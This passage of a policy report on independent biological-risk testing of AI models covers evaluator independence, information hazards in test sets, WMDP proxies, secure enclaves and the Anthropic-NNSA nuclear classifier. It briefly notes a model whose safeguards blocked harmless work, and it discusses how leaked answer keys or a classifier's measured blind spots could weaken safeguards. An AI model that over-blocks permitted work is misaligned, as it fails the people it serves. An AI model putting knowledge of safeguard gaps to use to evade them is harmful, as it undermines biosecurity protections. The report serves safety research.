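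People also move between these organisations. Chen Bo Calvin Zhang, who worked at Scale when he co-wrote a study of how much AI helps novices with computer-based biology, joined OpenAI in June 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the British prime minister, now leads Anthropic's international affairs, according to Reid (2026) in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (the government announced the sum in pounds).

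Neither man appears to have broken any rule, and moves like these spread knowledge, but they also make it harder to assemble a panel with no ties to the company being tested. Evaluators could at least publish how many specialists they used and how many of those had also advised the developer, without naming anyone.

The British lab that Reid described will probably compete for the same people. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced £100 million of public money for the lab, an independent non-profit, plus up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab will begin with early detection of biological threats and faster development of vaccines and treatments, rather than with testing AI models.

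The companies are contributing credits and access to models rather than cash (Stan, 2026, *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*). A lab that relies on donated access for its research will find it awkward to criticise the donors. That is a good reason to keep model testing at UK AISI, which was promised another £120 million in the same announcement.

### Which remedies cover biology

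Accreditation would let a public body vouch for evaluators that meet certain standards. Thurnherr and colleagues suggested reviewing how evaluators are run and publishing the requirements for accreditation. A 2026 Virginia law ordered a study of a related scheme, in which expert bodies would check AI systems that companies volunteered and give a seal of approval to those they judged safe. SecureBio welcomed the study, but nothing in the description of the study is specific to biology.

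A general accreditation seal could mislead people about biological testing, because an evaluator might have sound finances and excellent software engineers but no virologists. An accreditation body would need separate requirements for biological work, and specialists to check them. It would also have to avoid taking too many of those specialists away from testing.

Pooled funding would make an evaluator's income depend less on what it finds. Companies would pay into a common fund, and an independent board would choose who tests each model. The non-profit in the example would then expect to lose almost nothing from a worrying report, instead of 8% of its income, as long as the companies had no say over the board.

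The AI Safety Fund is a partial precedent. Several AI companies and charities set it up in 2023 with more than $10 million. It has given grants for biosecurity research, but it does not assign evaluators to new models. Its initial money would pay for about five trials the size of the Boston one, with nothing left for other risks.

Pooled money does not guarantee evaluators access to models. Thurnherr and colleagues therefore suggested that government institutes negotiate with companies on evaluators' behalf. The institute would see the contracts, and the company would find it harder to punish one evaluator for a report it disliked. CAISSI could do this in principle, but its small budget and lack of a permanent director weaken its bargaining position.

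SecureBio's proposal for required access would make independent biological evaluations a condition for any model that the federal government buys or uses. Developers that submitted to testing and dealt with the risks it revealed would get some protection from lawsuits. SecureBio would gain work from such a rule, but the idea has merit because the federal government is a large customer and can set conditions without a new regulator.

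The proposal has two gaps. A company with no federal business could ignore it, and someone would have to decide whether a developer had really dealt with a risk before the developer received legal protection. If the evaluator decided, the developer would have a strong reason to choose a lenient one. CAISSI or a court would be a better judge.

The EU already comes closer to requiring outside tests. Under its July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, signatories must assess risks that include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, and are generally expected to bring in independent outside evaluators. A signatory can go without them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe. The same applies if it searches early and finds nobody suitably qualified, so the shortage of specialists could become a valid excuse for having no outside test.

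Embedding evaluators in AI companies would deal with the problem of short notice. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to having third-party evaluators work inside it, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator who follows a model through its training could see a sudden improvement in its biology skills months before release and have time to arrange a proper trial.

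It is unclear whether any of these evaluators will be biologists. The pledges grew out of concern about the speed of AI development in general, so the places may go to machine-learning specialists. A company could reserve one place for someone with laboratory experience who can call on outside virologists and historians. That person should serve a fixed term and be paid by someone other than the company, since people who share an office for years tend to become less critical of one another.

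Thurnherr and colleagues cited a comparison of nine auditing systems in other industries. Public bodies tended to be more involved where risks were high and information was sensitive, but too much involvement could make a system less efficient. For biology, this supports having governments require tests and arrange access while several outside groups do most of the open work. If one government institute lost its funding, the other groups could continue.

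### Joint teams with clearances

Hersman and Nelson want to go further and put government and company specialists in the same team. Members from both sides would hold security clearances, so they could pool the government's intelligence with what the companies know about their models and users.

CAISSI's classified testing allows government specialists to examine a company's model in a secure place, but it doesn't necessarily let the company's scientists see intelligence about groups seeking biological weapons. An Anthropic biologist with a clearance could learn what a real group lacked and recognise that Claude was good at it. At present, an official would have to guess which of the model's many abilities mattered.

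Intelligence may help even more when a company searches its user records. Suppose a company's filters flag 20,000 accounts in a month, two of which belong to people planning an attack. A reviewer who opened one flagged account at random would have a one in 10,000 chance of finding either of them. If intelligence narrowed the list to 40 accounts, including one of the two, the chance would rise to one in 40, and a small team could read all 40 closely.

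In the same example, at least 39 of the 40 people would be innocent, perhaps students or vaccine researchers, yet an intelligence agency would have a reason to look at their private conversations. A joint team would need a legal basis for each request, approval from a judge or other independent official, and a rule for deleting records that revealed no threat. Hersman and Nelson did not discuss these safeguards in their short opinion article.

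Company staff would also face the same long waits for clearances as other contractors, and the foreign nationals among them usually couldn't get one at all. A cleared employee who received a secret warning could advise the colleagues who decide on a release to delay it, but she couldn't tell them why, so they would have to trust her.

To keep testing independent, a company's staff should not grade their employer's model, even in a secure room. Officials who work beside them every day may also grow reluctant to recommend a delay. A secret joint team would make any political pressure on CAISSI's findings harder to detect.

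The proposal is strongest for writing threat models and investigating suspicious users, which neither the government nor the companies can do well alone. It is weakest for judging whether a model is safe to release. A government could start with two or three cleared people from each leading company, who would help with the threat model and leave the grading to CAISI or UK AISI. For five companies, that would take only 10 to 15 clearances.

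## How dangerous detail is kept from spreading

Whenever a government or company borrows specialists, more people see dangerous detail. The evaluation those specialists produce is also an information hazard, meaning true information whose spread could help someone cause harm. Its answer key collects advice in one file that an attacker would otherwise have to get from dozens of people. Its list of tasks is hazardous even without answers, because it picks out the few things that matter for an attack from the thousands that biologists know. Its results show where a model's help is reliable and where it is wrong, so an attacker could use them to decide when to trust the model.

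Most single questions are much less dangerous than the whole collection. The makers of WMDP, the public set of multiple-choice questions, applied the same distinction to documents. Their collection of 24,453 biology documents draws on papers from PubMed, a public database, but they share it only with people who register, according to *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025).

A leaked answer key could also undo the safeguard of filtering dangerous material out of a model's training data. O'Brien and colleagues trained language models on text with dual-use biology removed. The models lacked this knowledge but could still use it when someone supplied it in a prompt.

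A stolen test could even help someone build a more dangerous model. Developers routinely adjust a model until it scores better on a test, and a hostile developer could do the same with a test of dangerous abilities. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024), written for the US testing centre then called AISI, noted that useful and harmful abilities in biology often overlap, so a test of one can measure the other. It therefore recommended building cybersecurity alongside each evaluation method.

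### Harmless substitutes

Evaluators can avoid writing down the most dangerous details by testing closely related knowledge instead. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) sorts knowledge into ordinary science, expert knowledge that comes close to weapons work, and weapons instructions. Its questions cover only the middle level. Some are about research that an attacker would have to master first, some are about subjects near the edge of what is sensitive, and others are about one component of a weapon.

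Specialists used their knowledge of the dangerous material to produce a set of questions safe enough to publish. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question for quality. Li and colleagues removed any question that an expert flagged as sensitive, and two more specialists judged the sensitivity of every biology and chemistry question. Lawyers then checked the set against US export control rules. The whole set, which also covers hacking, cost more than $200,000. Li and colleagues announced 4,157 questions, but the version that *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) describes has about 3,670.

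Li and colleagues also used the questions they had screened out to test whether WMDP is a good proxy. They privately gave two models the 122 biology questions they had removed as too sensitive, and both models scored about the same on these as on the public questions. This supports using WMDP as a proxy, but with so few questions, the test could have missed a real difference of up to about nine percentage points. Both models were also small ones that anyone could download in early 2024.

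A proxy fails when a model can do the harmless task without having the dangerous ability, or the reverse. Li and colleagues acknowledged that a high WMDP score does not make a model unsafe, since the model may be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence. O'Brien and colleagues made stricter versions of the biology questions, because multiple-choice tests can contain clues that let a model pick the right option without knowing the subject. Publishing the questions creates another problem, because later models may have seen them in training.

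For specialised biological models, evaluators can sometimes reuse an existing test. Johns Hopkins described how the developers of ESM3, which designs proteins, used a standard test of protein prediction to compare two versions of their model, one of them trained without data on potentially worrying viruses. That version did worse on viral proteins but about as well on others. The comparison didn't require anyone to write a hazardous question. This approach works only where scientists have already published suitable laboratory data, and it measures prediction rather than help to a person.

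### Splitting the pathway

Evaluators can also divide an attack into parts and show each contributor only one. One specialist writes questions about a laboratory skill and another writes questions about avoiding detection. Neither sees the outline that connects the parts, so anyone who leaks can reveal only a fraction of the test.

No evaluator appears to have published an account of splitting a biological pathway this way from start to finish. WMDP's component questions come closest. In the biothreat framework described earlier, question writers worked on individual tasks, but ten specialists had seen and corrected the whole outline. Somebody always has to see the whole outline, if only to check that no part is missing.

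Splitting a test into parts can hide the most important result, which is whether the model can help with the whole path. If a model has an 80% chance of giving adequate help with each of five independent parts, its chance of giving adequate help with all five is only about 33% (0.8⁵). In practice the parts depend on one another, and a plan often fails because a choice at one stage causes a problem at the next. A small trusted group therefore still has to write and grade at least one test of the whole path.

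Specialists who write a test in isolation will probably make more mistakes, because they can't consult their colleagues. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that secrecy hurt covert weapons programmes for the same reason.

### Holding questions back

Many evaluators publish a test's scores but keep its questions private. SecureBio does this with ABLE, and PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a NIST programme that evaluates AI models on "blind datasets". Evaluators keep questions private partly to protect the public and partly to prevent models from learning them.

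A redacted sample can show readers what kind of question the evaluators ask. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the proposed reporting standard, includes an invented example with the pathogen and all the laboratory steps blacked out. Readers still learn the format, the approximate length of the missing answer, and that the question is about average in difficulty for the test. They can tell it from a simple quiz question, but they can't check the answer.

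Questions are harder to keep from the developer than from the public, because a leading model usually runs on its developer's computers and every question an outsider asks passes through them. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) wrote in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google has relied on contracts and on systems that keep no record of the questions. An evaluator who accepts such an arrangement has to trust the company to follow it.

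Private questions also get less scrutiny. Any virologist can point out a wrong official answer to a public question, but fewer experts see a private test, so its errors may go uncorrected for years.

### Classified rooms and bare verdicts

CAISSI's May 2026 agreements allow classified tests, in which officials can ask questions that draw on intelligence and decide which results to release. This protects sources better than any other method, but it excludes nearly all the virologists who could spot a mistake. Findings based on secret material are usually secret too, so a company may be told that its model is dangerous without learning why.

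In a milder version of the same idea, the testers give the company only a score or a verdict, which its staff can receive without a clearance. A single "pass" or "fail" reveals almost nothing about the questions, but separate scores for nine stages of an attack reveal much more, especially if the company can change its model, resubmit it and see which scores move. The testers can limit this by rounding the scores and allowing only two or three attempts.

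The less detail a developer gets about a test result, the less it can do to fix the problem. A developer that knows only that its model failed in biology has to block a large part of the subject or guess what to block. Blocking too much stops harmless work, as Anthropic found with Claude Fable 5.

### Computing on data that neither side reveals

An evaluator who wants to hide the questions and a company that wants to hide its model can both use a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer chip that keeps its contents encrypted. Even the machine's owner should not be able to read them. The chip also produces a signed record of the software it is running, which both sides can check.

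*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a pilot that OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for this purpose, ran with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic. AISI's staff held the questions and Anthropic's staff held the model. Each also supplied a fake copy in the same format. A researcher wrote the test code using the fakes, and both organisations read and approved it. The real files then went into the enclave encrypted, the code ran, and the researcher received the result. The enclave then shut down and deleted what remained.

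The process took 28 minutes with everyone on one call. Most of that time went on agreeing what to run, and the computing took just over a minute. Nothing in the pilot was secret, since GPT-2, a 2019 model, stood in for Anthropic's models and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for AISI's questions. Trask and colleagues listed several unsolved problems, including that the researcher could see the model's design and that large groups of chips might leak information through the timing of their messages.

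NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (March 2026) announced joint research into testing AI systems when the model, the data or the questions must stay confidential. It gives national security as one possible reason for confidentiality, but reports no results and doesn't mention biology.

Google went further in August, in a trial with OpenMined, Singapore's AI Safety Institute and two other organisations. Isaac and colleagues reported that the evaluators could not see the weights of a Gemini Flash Lite model (the numbers that make it work) and Google could not see the evaluators' questions. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, these were real, unpublished questions that MLCommons and the Singapore institute had held in reserve. The enclave ran in Google's cloud, so a suspicious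 evaluator would want an independent expert to examine the signed record.

Enclaves solve a problem of trust between two organisations, but biology tests carry other risks. If a model without safeguards writes a dangerous answer, software can grade it inside the enclave, but a specialist who grades it sees the dangerous details. The company also can't see what evaluators ask, so it can't notice if one is misusing the model. Sensitive tests in an enclave would therefore need carefully chosen evaluators as well as good encryption.

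### Vetting the contributors

Every other safeguard depends on the people who see the material keeping quiet about it. Evaluators can check a contributor's identity, employer and publications, and governments can add security vetting. These checks reduce the number of people with access, but they can still approve someone untrustworthy. If the FBI was right, a trusted government scientist sent the 2001 anthrax letters.

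Limiting how many people see a test matters as much as choosing trustworthy ones. If each of 100 contributors has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking the test, the chance of at least one leak is about 9.5%. Vetting that halved each person's risk would lower this to about 4.9%, and so would showing the test to only 50 people. Vetting also excludes some of the best specialists. An ordinary reference check and a confidentiality agreement are probably enough for a test built from published virology, but the full outline of an attack needs much stronger protection.

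### A filter for nuclear conversations

Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, combined several of these methods when they built a classifier, software that sorts conversations with Claude into harmless and worrying ones. The NNSA couldn't reveal nuclear secrets, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations.

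The partnership began in April 2024. NNSA staff spent a year red teaming Claude models in a secure environment, then used this work to list signs that a conversation might concern weapons rather than energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic wrote that the agency prepared the list at a classification level the company could read. The agency also supplied some example prompts but did not share the classified knowledge behind them.

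Anthropic used the list to build the classifier and wrote its own test conversations, so it never had to hand over real ones from users. It wrote more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The company ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which confirmed whether the labels were right without having to explain why. The two then refined the classifier and repeated the process.

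In this test the classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. It labelled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly. These figures reveal something about the test itself. Every error was a worrying prompt that the classifier missed, so if h is the share of worrying prompts:

5.2% × h = 3.8%, which gives h ≈ 73%

Only about 80 of the roughly 300 prompts were harmless. Even if the classifier flagged none of those 80, its false alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%, at the 95% confidence level. If people held a million harmless conversations about nuclear subjects and ten in which someone sought help with a weapon, the classifier would catch nine or ten of the ten. At a false alarm rate of 1%, it would also flag 10,000 harmless conversations.

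Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that Anthropic used material based on the agency's list both to train the classifier and to test it. A high score therefore shows that the classifier recognises the signs on the list, but not whether the list is complete.

Anthropic then ran the classifier on part of Claude's real traffic. It wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East, but a second step, which summarised several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's red teamers, who didn't know it was running. This is encouraging, but the red teamers were deliberately provocative, and a real attacker would be more careful.

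### Why biology is harder to filter

Anthropic offered the project as a model for other areas of national security, and some of it would carry over to biology. For example, officials could label invented conversations without giving reasons, but the list of warning signs would be harder to carry over.

American law already keeps nuclear weapon design secret, and very few people outside the government need to ask about it. By contrast, most of the dangerous information in biology is public, and a vaccine developer may ask the same question as an attacker. A precise list of worrying topics would itself be a hazard, because it would show attackers which published papers to read. A vague list would be safer to share but would flag ordinary science.

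Li and colleagues had the same difficulty when they tried to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. Their method cut one small model's score on WMDP's biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The model's general knowledge score fell by only 1.5 points, but it lost a good deal of its knowledge of introductory virology.

A biological filter would also need advice from several agencies, since no single agency has the role in biology that the NNSA has in the nuclear field. The most promising place to start is probably the small part of biology that governments keep secret, such as the weaknesses of detectors, because officials could copy the nuclear method fairly closely there.

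### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

A dispute over two papers shows how hard it is to restrict biological findings once the research is done. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin submitted the papers to *Science* and *Nature*. The teams had made forms of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people.

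In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals print the conclusions and leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. Fouchier had already presented his findings at a conference, and editors and reviewers had read both manuscripts. The government wanted to give the missing details to scientists and health officials who needed them, but nobody found a workable way to decide who qualified or to stop recipients from passing them on.

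In February 2012, experts at a World Health Organization meeting favoured eventually publishing both papers in full. In March the advisory board reviewed revised versions and changed its mind, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his paper to *Science*, then granted one. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June. Findings from this line of research have since been used in test questions, including a sample WMDP question, printed by O'Brien and colleagues, about the spread of H5N1 between mammals.

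The attempt at restriction did delay publication by some months, and flu researchers paused such experiments for about a year. An evaluation is easier to control than a scientific paper, because the people who write it can agree to confidentiality before they start and don't need to publish it to advance their careers. That agreement has to come first, so evaluators should decide who may see the questions, and what to publish about them, before any specialist writes one.

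### What secrecy costs outsiders

Secrecy prevents outsiders from repeating a test to check its result. In June 2025 Ho and Berg examined what eight AI companies had published about their biological tests. Anthropic described ten tests for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI described four for o3 and o4-mini. Ho and Berg found no public information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested for biological risk. Even for the most open companies, they had to take the results largely on trust.

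They accepted that fear of information hazards explained some of the gaps, but doubted that it explained them all. Companies often left out how they had prompted the model and who had done the red teaming. A general description of the prompting would rarely help an attacker. Naming the red teamers needs slightly more care, because a published list would be useful to anyone who wanted to recruit or threaten a specialist. Companies could avoid most of that danger by instead naming the organisation and giving the number of people and their fields.

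*STREAM (ChemBio)*, published two months later, addresses this kind of criticism by listing 28 items that a company should report, such as the number of questions, the graders' qualifications, the safeguards active during the test and any notable disagreement about what the results meant. A report gets a full point, half a point or nothing for each item. When a detail is too sensitive to publish, the company can still get credit by showing it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and printing that body's statement about it.

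The statement from an outside body is the most useful idea in the standard because it lets someone check a test without publishing it. The body must be competent and willing to make such a statement. UK AISI could do it, but CAISSI has reportedly stopped publishing even its own assessments.

The standard assesses how well a test is reported, not how good the test is, so a company could describe a poor test thoroughly and meet every criterion. The first version also deals mainly with question sets and gives only preliminary advice on uplift trials. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the standard with three company reports from the spring of 2025, all published before it. Gupta and colleagues wrote in 2026 that no report had met all the criteria.

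Their own paper shows how much a developer can safely disclose. It gives the size of each group, the education that volunteers needed, and a verdict for each type of weapon. It calls an uplift "material" only if the gain was statistically significant and equal to at least 10% of the scale, both for new plans and for revised ones. After the radiological result, Amazon changed the model and reported that it no longer exceeded the thresholds. The paper describes the model only as a "pre-release frontier model", so other researchers could copy the design but not check the result.

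The system cards and technical reports that companies published with new models in 2026 contain some of the same information. Anthropic gave average marks and the graders' overall view for Claude Mythos Preview, and Reflection disclosed its trial's time limit and small sample. Outsiders still could not see how the results led to the verdicts, which was Mowshowitz's complaint about Anthropic's CB-2 decision.

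Companies could supply that link at very little risk. Under the reporting standard, a company should state which scores would count as strong evidence for or against a dangerous ability, and whether it chose them before the test. In the standard's invented example, a score below 60% is strong evidence against the ability, and a higher score leads to more testing. Publishing a number like that does not help an attacker, and a company that still thought it too sensitive to publish could file it with UK AISI before the test began.

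| Safeguard | What it protects | Whom it excludes | What outsiders can still check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy tasks | The most dangerous details, which stay out of the test | Nobody, if the evaluator publishes the test | Questions, answers and scores, though whether the substitute is a good one remains a matter of judgement |
| Splitting the pathway | The overall plan of an attack | Each contributor, from everyone else's part | Any part that the evaluator publishes, but not how well the parts fit together |
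| Holding questions back | The answer key and the test's future usefulness | The public and, if possible, developers | Scores and redacted samples |
| Classified testing | Intelligence and its sources | Everyone without a clearance, including most virologists | Only what officials choose to release |
| Passing on only a score or verdict | The questions and the model's answers | Anyone who needs to know why a model failed | The result, but not whether it was right |
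| Secure enclaves | The evaluator's questions and the company's model | Each side, from the other's material | The signed record of the software, and the test code if both sides publish it |
| Vetting contributors | All the material, against careless or hostile insiders | People who can't pass the checks or won't wait for them | The rules for vetting, but not individual decisions |
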